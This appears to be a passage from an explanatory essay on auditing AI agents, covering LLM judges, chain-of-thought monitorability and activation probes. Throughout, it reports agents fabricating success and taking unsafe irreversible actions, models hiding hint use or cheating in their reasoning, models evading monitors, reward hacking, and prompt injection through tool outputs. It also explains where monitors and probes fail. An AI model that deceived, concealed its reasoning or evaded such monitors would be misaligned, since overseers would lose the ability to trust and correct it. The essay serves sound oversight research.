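A high score can also come from the way people wrote the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined failures in simulated airline and retail customer service. In most of them, the agent gave up. By convention, the label for these failures marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the run. A rule that always names the last step is therefore right 67% to 96% of the time without reading anything. Naagarajan and Streif also replayed 596 failures to look for an action that made success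 impossible, and found such an action in only 66 of them. On those 66, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

They propose reporting how far a method beats the best fixed guess. The methods they tested did not beat that guess on the give-up failures, though several published systems still clearly beat it on other data. This objection applies less to the terminal and software runs, because their first mistakes occur at many different points.

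### Telling a failed run from a good one

A reviewer may need a judge only to pick which runs to read. Judges do better at this than at finding the exact step, but the results in the last two columns of the table are still discouraging. GPT-5.5 caught most of the failed software runs, but its scores imply that it also flagged about 161 of the 294 sound ones. Opus 4.6 raised far fewer false alarms but missed two-thirds of the failures.

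Evaluators often combine the two columns into a single score, F1. Flagging every software run would give an F1 of 67.5%, and only GPT-5.5 did better, with 69.9%. On the terminal runs, three-quarters of which had failed, flagging everything would give 85.7%, and the best judge scored 88.2%. F1 favors flagging everything because it gives no credit for leaving good runs alone, but these comparisons still show that a high F1 can mean little.

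In an extreme case, Naagarajan and Streif found that a judge built on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model labeled 99% of their runs failures. About 90% of the runs had in fact failed, so the judge was usually right, but its confidence scores distinguished failed runs from successful ones no better than chance. The model was fairly small and used a single prompt, so a stronger judge might do better. But the task is hard for any reader of the transcript, because success depended on the final state of a database, and an agent can end with the same polite message whether it succeeded or failed.

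An agent's closing message is a poor basis for a summary. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct on its own. In 38.5% of runs, the agent never acknowledged going wrong after its first mistake, according to model judges that read its later reasoning. A summary that relies on the agent's account would often repeat the error with more confidence than the evidence supports.

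Successful runs can also contain problems. A safety audit in the same study found 65 unsafe actions, some in runs that had passed. Three-quarters were irreversible, and a keyword search missed 77% of them. Some agents also fabricated success. The audit's two judges differed most on this kind of finding, so the count is less certain than the human labels.

### When judges agree and are still wrong

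Taking the majority view of several judges helps with these errors when the judges make different mistakes. But models learn from similar text and read the same transcript under the same rubric, so they can all accept the same plausible but false statement. Agreement shows that a label is repeatable, but testing whether it is valid, meaning right, requires a standard outside the judges, usually careful human labels. Pilditch and colleagues make the same distinction about the agreement figures that Transect reports.

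In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent by Launching a Wild Code* (2026), three model judges agreed moderately with each other about how well an agent's conclusions were grounded in its trace. On 50 items that people also scored, the weighted kappa between model and human scores was only 0.116. Nearly all the model scores were within one point of the human ones on a short scale, but the judges couldn't pick out the conclusions that people considered poorly grounded.

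Raw agreement with people can mislead too, especially when one answer is much more common. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), one judge checked whether the simulated user in each test had behaved properly. It agreed with a human annotator on 77 of 100 runs. That figure alone would mislead a reviewer, because the annotator passed 90 of the runs, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 90. The reported kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.142. Together, these figures mean the judge must have caught four of the ten runs the annotator failed and wrongly failed 17 that the annotator passed.

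Model judges can match people closely when the criteria are specific. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone assistants, a judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of rubric criteria across 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.89. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a judge gave the same score as people on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. When they disagreed, the judge most often gave full credit for something only partly done. Evaluators can therefore tighten the rubric's wording or be more skeptical of full marks.

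Human labels also show where the question put to a judge is unclear. *ScopeBench* (2026) compared a judge with five annotators on whether agents had stayed within the limits of an assignment. The annotators were unanimous on 68 of 100 runs, and the judge agreed with them on 67 of those. It flagged nine of the 26 runs that most annotators had cleared, but in eight of those nine, at least one annotator had also seen a violation. A clearer definition of the limits would probably help more in those cases than further work on the judge.

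A human sample tests a judge better when it is large and wasn't used to develop the judge. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes building a transcript check as a loop of design and validation. Repeatedly adjusting the prompt will fit it to the examples used in the loop, so the evaluator needs fresh ones for the final test. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) used 30 items for development and 30 for the final test. Two models qualified as judges, which required a kappa of at least 0.70 on both sets and that people reject no more than 15% of the lies the judge reported. But 30 items are too few to show that a judge is very accurate, since one that made no errors on them could still have a true error rate of about 10%.

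### The analyst's choices

Two careful analysts can reach different conclusions from the same transcripts because each has to choose a judge, write a rubric, decide whether to label single tool calls or whole episodes, and pick a way to summarise the labels. Even if each choice is sensible, an analyst who tries many combinations and reports only one can produce a finding that nobody else would reproduce.

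Changing only the judge can change the result substantially. Five models rated how well the same coding agents decided when to stop, and the models' average scores ranged from 2.63 to 3.65 on a four-point scale. *iOSWorld* (2026) used five alternative judges to re-score 128 runs by a phone agent, and one erred in the opposite direction from all the others. A company that switches judges between testing last year's agent and this year's could mistake the effect of the new judge for a change in the agent's behaviour.

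The analyst's choices can also affect how closely a judge appears to agree with people. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 between its judge and people, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreeing with the judge. A fairer report would give the kappas with those cases excluded or counted as disagreements, so that readers could see how much they affect the result.

In a study by Rahman and colleagues, two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.66 when sorting mistakes into ten broad families, but only 0.30 when using 88 detailed categories. The researchers sensibly drew their conclusions from the broad families. An analyst can check agreement in the same way before trusting a chart with dozens of precise-looking labels, ideally with a rubric fixed before seeing the results.

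### People who rely on a summary

The benchmarks above score a model working alone. They don't measure how well a person does with the model's report, which is what a reviewer needs to know. The person might notice that a label makes no sense and open the transcript, or might accept the label because the tool is usually right. Psychologists call the second tendency automation bias, which means giving too much weight to a machine's output and looking less hard for evidence against it.

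A controlled study of summaries would randomly assign reviewers to judge transcripts with known faults, either with or without a summary, and measure their time and accuracy. It would need to include some wrong summaries, whose harm an average could hide. Suppose ten of 100 runs have wrong summaries. Without summaries, reviewers judge 80 of the runs correctly, including eight of those ten. With summaries, they judge 90 correctly, but only two of those ten. Their overall accuracy has improved, but they now miss most of the problems that the summaries leave out.

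A judge's citations can help a reviewer. In ScopeBench, annotators marked 74 runs as violations by majority vote. For 70 of these, the judge cited at least one tool call that three or more annotators had independently marked as out of scope. But citations can't point to what a summary omits, and a reviewer with a hundred more runs to check has little reason to look for it.

Teams can make reviewers less likely to defer to the automated verdict by having them record their own view of some runs before seeing it. They can also mix unflagged runs into the queue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a record that keeps the automated proposal separate from the attribution a person signs, which lets a manager count how often reviewers overrule the tool. If a reviewer almost never overrules it, the tool may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped checking.

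### One harmful run in ten thousand

A judge can be accurate on each run and still produce mostly false alarms, if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Take 1,000,000 runs of which 100 are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- true alarms: 90% of 100 = 90
- false alarms: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- share of flags that are right: 90 ÷ 10,089 = 0.9%

One person spending half an hour on each flagged run would need about 5,000 hours to check them all, or nearly two and a half years of full-time work. The assumed false-alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic. Even the cautious Opus 4.6 flagged about 17% of the sound runs in Rahman and colleagues' software data. It was looking for any mistake, a vaguer target than harm, but at that rate the million runs would produce about 170,000 false alarms.

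The usual solution is to have a second judge check everything the first one flags. If the second judge has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it keeps 81 of the 90 harmful runs and only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. Of the remaining 181 flags, 45% are correct, and a person could review them all in about 90 hours. But the second judge also misses nine harmful runs, in addition to the ten the first judge never flagged.

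Independence does nearly all the work in that calculation. Some harmless runs will look bad to any judge, such as an authorised security test that resembles an attack. Suppose the second judge always repeats a certain share of the first judge's false alarms and wrongly flags 1% of the others. To keep the comparison simple, assume it still keeps 81 harmful runs:

| False alarms the second judge always repeats | False alarms left | Flags that are right |
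|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 45% |
| 10% | 1,090 | 6.9% |
| 50% | 5,050 | 1.6% |
| All | 9,999 | 0.8% |

Even a 10% overlap removes most of the benefit. A different model may help, but if it reads the same transcript under the same rubric, the overlap could easily exceed 10%. A person who reads the first judge's explanation before looking at the run isn't fully independent either.

Running both judges on every run and flagging anything that either one flags would reduce misses. If their errors were independent, the pair would catch 99 of the 100 harmful runs but would also raise about 19,900 false alarms. If both overlook the same quiet failures, the second judge adds no catches, but many of the extra false alarms remain.

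These error rates are hard to measure. A random sample of 1,000 runs would give a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate but has only about a 10% chance of containing a harmful run. ScopeBench drew one of its human-labelled samples half from runs the judge had flagged and half from runs it had cleared, then weighted the results to match the full set. This uses the annotators' time well but would still not catch misses this rare. To estimate how many harmful runs a judge misses, an evaluator needs a separate collection of runs known to be harmful, and the estimate holds only if future harmful runs resemble them.

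Naagarajan and Streif conclude that a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace the reviewers. Reviewers with time for 200 runs can then start with the most suspicious, but they won't see a harmful run that the monitor ranks low. A second stage adds more if it uses different evidence from the first, such as the final state of the database or the email service's log.

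## Does an agent's written reasoning show why it acted?

The final state of a database or the email service's log can help establish what Dana's agent did, but not why it opened the payroll. A reviewer's best clue to the reason is usually the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. The agent's call to `read_file` would look like a clumsy search if it had written "payroll may list contractors, so Harlow could be in here" just before, but like snooping if it had written "I wonder what the director earns".

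Models sometimes write plainly what they intend to do or why. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites models that wrote "Let's sabotage", or that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, during programming tasks. They found that this can catch cheating far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone.

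This candour probably comes from training. Developers mostly reward reasoning models for the final result and don't score the reasoning, so the models have little direct incentive to make their reasoning look good.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports what caused the answer or action. It is monitorable if a reader can tell from it whether the behaviour of interest occurred. An agent that writes "I'll open every file until I find Harlow" lets a reviewer predict that it will open files it doesn't need, even if something else determined which file it opened first. Reasoning can also be faithful but so technical that the reader misjudges it.

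Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested how well AI models could judge reasoning about security flaws in code. Three model judges saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. On one model's work, their majority verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case, the judges accepted a claim about a memory error that two human reviewers rejected as technically wrong. The human reviewers agreed with each other moderately well, so the material could be assessed. The study also found some evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the answers, so the judges' failure doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful.

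In a second experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers a planted expert opinion had changed. But a rule that used only the final answer did just as well. A test of chain-of-thought monitoring therefore needs a comparison with a monitor without access to the reasoning.

### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Nobody can directly observe what caused a model's answer, so researchers plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it. The best-known version is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. It worked like this:

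1. A model answered a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers asked the same question again with a hint pointing to one of the answers.
3. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it. When reinforcement learning increased the models' use of hints to earn rewards, they mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

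Those models are now old. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size had little to do with it. The type of hint mattered a good deal:

| What the hint claimed | Answers switched to the hint | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
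|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models most often mentioned the hints that involved exploiting the grader or using stolen answers, which is encouraging for a reviewer looking for misconduct.

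These percentages are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly double its score in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. A second automatic scoring method raised the average across all models from 69.7% to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's score from 68.3% to 98.9%. Young had no human labels to show which method was more accurate. Some of the switched answers may also have resulted from a model's uncertainty rather than from the hint it didn't mention.

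Reviewers also need to know which parts of the model's output the transcript includes. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question may leave no room for an acknowledgement. Either way, a transcript that includes only the final answers would omit most of these acknowledgements.

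*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard benchmark questions with no planted hints, although models trained to reason at length reasoned more faithfully than others.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to score monitorability directly. In one kind of test, as *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes it, researchers make a change that alters the model's answer. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought then has to detect the influence. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula for the score, which is called g-mean²:

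g-mean² = share of real cases caught × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others has a g-mean² of 0.72, the product of the two rates. Flagging every software run got a respectable F1 score, but its g-mean² is zero because it clears nothing. G-mean² doesn't reflect how rare the behaviour is, however. In the example of 100 harmful runs in a million, the judge would score 0.89 even though fewer than 1% of its flags were right.

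In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked a model to rate whether a person could follow the written reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly at the time. The paper presents the method as a complement to tests with models that are trying to avoid detection.

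### The case for preserving readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave two reasons why a model's written reasoning might be monitorable: models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to, and they have to do so on hard enough tasks.

The second reason depends on how a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, processes text. Information moves through a stack of layers in one direction, from earlier layers to later ones. An intermediate result from a late layer can reach the early layers only if the model writes a token and reads it back. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text, which people can usually understand because models learn from human language.

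If the most serious harms require long planning, at least some of that planning should appear where a monitor can read it. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

They also acknowledged that some harmful actions need very little reasoning. An agent could open a payroll file, for example, without writing a word about why, so the argument from necessity gives Dana no assurance. The model can also do the incriminating reasoning internally while its written reasoning looks harmless. They therefore recommended monitoring the chain of thought in addition to other safety methods.

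### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

Monitorability also fell in ordinary tests without any such instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes this mostly to shorter, less informative reasoning. Astra seems less likely to write its reasoning down and less reliant on doing so. When it reasoned at length, monitorability mostly recovered, but some of the loss remained in tests of destructive actions and in one set of health questions.

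Monitors that saw only actions scored higher on Astra than on Sol, while those that saw both actions and reasoning generally scored lower on Astra. OpenAI doesn't consider all the action-only gains real improvements. It traced one of them mostly to two Sol runs in which long reasoning had confused the monitor, partly about whether approval came before the agent ran the code.

AISI tested how much Astra could do with no written reasoning. It estimated that the model could solve half of competition maths problems about 31 minutes long, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, although the style was more compressed and more phrases were unclear. It could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it drew no conclusion about the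 model's overall monitorability.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible.

### Whether the signal will last

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable. In *An Alien Mind*, he writes that agents now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and that developers have to supervise many of those messages. He adds that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

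Training can also make written reasoning less informative in subtler ways. If developers reward final answers that look good, the reasoning may change too, because the same model produces both. Rewarding shorter reasoning could lead the model to leave out the parts that are useful to reviewers, although *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* argues that this doesn't always happen.

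Changes in model design may matter more in the long run. A looped Transformer runs information through the same layers several times, so it can reason more before it has to write. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), reports that Astra used this design alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra than about competitors extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Davies and Bearman say OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

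*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* disputes OpenAI's explanation for the decline. It quotes Korbak, now at OpenAI, who attributes the drop to a jump in intelligence and not to design changes or direct pressure on the reasoning. The post argues that the drop is too large for a jump in intelligence to explain. By its estimate, a model with Astra's general ability would reach five to nine minutes on AISI's maths test, but AISI measured 31. That gap is a reasonable ground for suspicion, though AISI warned that the 31-minute figure might be inflated. The cause matters because a developer could reverse a design choice, while a decline caused by greater ability would probably continue.

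Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five measurements regularly so that outsiders can follow the trend: whether the model still needs written reasoning, whether people can read that reasoning, whether it is faithful, how much harm a monitor misses, and how much reading the reasoning adds to watching actions alone. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had together reported all five, but no single company had.

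### Reasoning as evidence in an audit

If Dana's log includes the sentence about contractors, a reviewer can check that reason against what the agent did next. An agent that was really looking for Harlow should have moved on when the payroll didn't list a caterer. If it copied the salaries into a message, the stated reason looks much weaker. The reasoning might also show that the agent had misread its instructions, or that it was following instructions it found in one of the files.

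But the reasoning is still the model's own account, so it can't prove that the agent opened the file or that the stated reason was the real one, even if the log is signed. Missing reasoning proves little either, because a capable model may not have needed to write any.

The log should also record what kind of text it holds. Many providers release only a summary of the reasoning, and Li and colleagues warn that a summary can drop doubts and changes of mind or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of summaries were missing on long simulated hacking runs. A reviewer who finds a blank needs to know whether the model wrote nothing, the provider withheld the text or the harness failed to save it.

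Some designs leave the reasoning out of the record, including Agent Flight Recorder, a proposed logging system for agents. Privacy is one good reason, since an agent that has read the payroll may repeat people's salaries in its reasoning. Providers also have reason to withhold the raw text, because it sometimes contains dangerous information and competitors could train their own models on it.

Routinely disclosing an agent's reasoning could also make it less reliable as evidence of why the agent acted. According to Pachocki, OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid later pressure to supervise that reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had a similar worry about showing reasoning to users, but made no recommendation for or against it. Audits could create the same pressure if developers began training models to write reasoning that auditors would like.

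An operator can reduce these risks by storing the reasoning separately, with restricted access and a shorter retention period. The main log would still hold the tool calls and results, which are enough to check whether the agent opened the payroll. A reviewer could then request the reasoning for that one step.

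## How well do classifiers that read a model's internal activity detect bad behaviour?

Even if Dana's agent wrote nothing about why it opened the payroll, a program can read the numbers, called activations, that the model computed while producing that tool call. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of activations, often thousands long, which feeds into the next layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and estimates whether some property is present, such as deception or an attempt at hacking.

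Probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations they read. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model that reads the text, even one with only four billion parameters, needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

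### Turning activations into a score

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which calculates a score s for each token:

s = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The expression w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. To train the probe, researchers collect examples labelled good or bad, record the activations, and use a standard procedure to adjust w and b until the bad examples score high and the good ones low. They then choose a threshold, and the probe flags anything that scores above it.

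Suppose a model had only three activations per token, and training produced w = (3, 1, 2) and b = −1, with a threshold of 3. While Dana's agent writes the call that opens the payroll, h is (1.2, −0.6, 1.0):

s = 3 × 1.2 + 1 × (−0.6) + 2 × 1.0 − 1 = 4.0

The probe flags this token. Later, in the email to Tom, h is (0.1, 0.4, −0.6), so the score is 0.3 + 0.4 − 1.2 − 1 = −1.5 and the probe raises no flag.

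Software often converts s to a number between 0 and 1, so a score of 4.0 would become 0.98. The 0.98 doesn't mean a 98% chance of misconduct, because training sets usually contain far more bad behaviour than ordinary use does.

### From single tokens to a whole run

A run contains many tokens, and a reviewer wants one answer. Suppose Dana's run has 1,000 scored tokens, of which the ten that deal with the payroll score 4 and the rest score −1. A second, harmless run has one stray token that scores 4. There are several ways to combine the scores:

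| Method | Run with the payroll | Harmless run | Flagged at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −0.95 | −0.995 | Neither |
| Highest single token | 4.0 | 4.0 | Both |
| Highest average over any ten tokens in a row | 4.0 | −0.5 | Payroll run only |
| Highest moving average, half weight on the newest token | 4.0 | 1.5 | Payroll run only |

Averaging the scores over the whole run dilutes a short episode, and more so in longer runs. Taking the highest token score avoids this, but a longer run has more chances to contain a stray high score. The last two methods require high scores to persist. Anthropic trains its probes with averages over 16 consecutive tokens but uses a moving average in operation, because a moving average requires storing only one number between tokens.

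An attention probe takes a weighted average, using weights it learned in training, so that tokens likely to matter count for more.

### Early deception probes

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an early study called *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. To build such probes, researchers usually run a set of simple examples through a model twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. They then train the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart.

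The Apollo tests included fictional scenarios that encourage a model to deceive. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, which company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives it an opportunity to lie.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, cite this study as evidence that probes can reliably detect deceptive intent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that the study's tests can show this, because a model playing a trading bot may not intend to deceive anyone. Chughtai and Nanda co-wrote both papers. I find the second paper more convincing on this point because it examines the test scenarios in detail.

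### Probes in production

Google DeepMind built probes to detect when users ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes mostly on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They compared the probes with two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which were given the same prompts.

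| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe, highest tokens | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |
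| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% |

The first two rows show the same trade-off as Dana's example, on real data. The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, while the probe that used the highest-scoring tokens caught them all but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. The third probe, which Google DeepMind selected for further experiments, did reasonably well at both catching attacks and avoiding false alarms.

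The paper compares classifiers overall using a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. In its results table, one probe has an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro, which contradicts the paper's claim that this probe outperformed all the language models. Elsewhere the paper calls the performance "comparable", which is fairer. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

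Probe scores can also determine when to run a more expensive classifier. In a cascade, the probe clears inputs with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and passes the rest to a language model. A cascade using Flash as the language model had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini, drawing on these findings.

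Anthropic's cascade is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from every layer during each exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a language model trained as a classifier. In the final score, the probe has a weight of 0.55 and the classifier has a weight of 0.45.

Cunningham and colleagues evaluated this system in a shadow deployment on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on everything. Some of the flags were presumably correct, so the false-alarm rate can't have been much above 0.05%, but the traffic wasn't labelled, so they couldn't measure how many harmful exchanges got through. To test for misses, Anthropic paid people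 to attack the system, and they found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours.

The two stages also make different mistakes. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores matched the small text classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' scores matched each other. So a probe may complement a text-reading judge better than a second one would.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, describes the same two stages for blocking cyber misuse, with training data weighted towards longer agent tasks. Anthropic has also extended its probes to cover warning signs from an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse.

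### Evidence from tool-using runs

Most of the evidence for probes still comes from single prompts and short chats. Kramár and colleagues tested only what users sent to the model, and Cunningham and colleagues cut recorded attacks off at 20,000 tokens when comparing probe designs. An agent's run can be hundreds of times longer, and much of its text comes from tools.

The most detailed test on agents is less encouraging. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in tool outputs. To predict whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B would follow the planted instructions, the probes read its activations just after it received them. The agent attempted each case ten times. An alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for that case, and an alarm on any unsafe attempt counted as a catch.

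One of the probes had an AUROC of 0.92. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms below 5%, that probe caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. This can happen when a few safe attempts score higher than nearly all the unsafe ones. They lower the AUROC only slightly, because it averages over all pairs of examples, but a threshold high enough to exclude them also misses nearly all the unsafe attempts.

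A different probe caught two of the 38 cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. At a threshold meant to allow 10%, it caught 20, but the actual false-alarm rate was 18.7%. A monitor that used only the visible text and information about the tools caught 22 with 20% false alarms, so reading the activations gave no clear advantage.

False alarms also accumulate when a probe checks a run repeatedly. If each check has a false-alarm rate of p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is:

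1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a classifier has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. Keeping that chance at 5% over twenty checks would require a false alarm rate of about 0.26% per check. Real checks on the same run are probably not independent, which would make the total lower, but developers should measure false alarms over whole runs.

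Setting a strict threshold with confidence takes many harmless runs. By Gao's formula, a developer who wants to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is below 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless examples. A limit of 1% requires 299, and 0.05% requires about 6,000. In a second test, on agents using a web-based business application, Gao had only 23 such examples and so set no threshold.

These results come from one fairly small model and small samples. Ten attempts per case is also a harsher test than a single run. Probes did better in Gao's two tests without agents. In one, the task was to identify user messages that described high-stakes situations, and adding activations to a text monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% at the 5% setting.

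Other work on agents looks for mistakes. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) found that GPT-OSS 20B failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and that a probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures on data similar to its training set. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that probes on middle layers could detect kinds of tool-calling error that were absent from their training data. These probes are useful for debugging, but forgetting a tool call is very different from deliberate misconduct.

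### Inputs unlike the training data

A change of writing style alone can defeat a probe. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), deception probes on Google's Gemma 3 models had AUROCs above 0.998 on standard data but failed when the style changed, doing no better than guessing on the largest model. The paper attributes this failure to the training data, because training on varied styles restored the AUROC to about 0.98, even on styles the probes had not seen.

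Probes can also be trained to handle long inputs. Adding long prompts to the training data for Google DeepMind's attention probe reduced the share of attacks it missed in long inputs from 88% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Probes that used the better ways of combining token scores had a similar overall error after training only on short prompts.

Both remedies require the developer to anticipate how inputs will differ. When Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite attacks to disguise them, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. A cascade catches some of the attacks the probe misses, but only those with uncertain probe scores, because the language model never reads inputs that the probe confidently clears.

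Developers can also cause such a shift themselves. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a probe built to a Google DeepMind design during training, to discourage models from exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Such training changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect, as *hacktrace* (2026) points out. A probe that worked before training therefore needs testing again afterwards.

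### Labels that do not establish intent

A deception probe needs examples correctly labelled as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have suitable ones. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and give three reasons why it is hard to label.

Some behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to influence what Alice believes. Researchers can investigate by varying the situation, for instance by checking whether the dog changes tactics when its owner is clearly sceptical.

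Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is trying to deceive. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a test scenario about a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president, the model wrote the agent's lie and described the agent's posture and steady voice. This looks more like fiction than an attempt to fool a reader.

Instructions can also change what a model appears to believe. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it was very hard to convince otherwise. If a prompt has really changed the model's belief, saying "I am Qwen" is a mistake rather than a lie.

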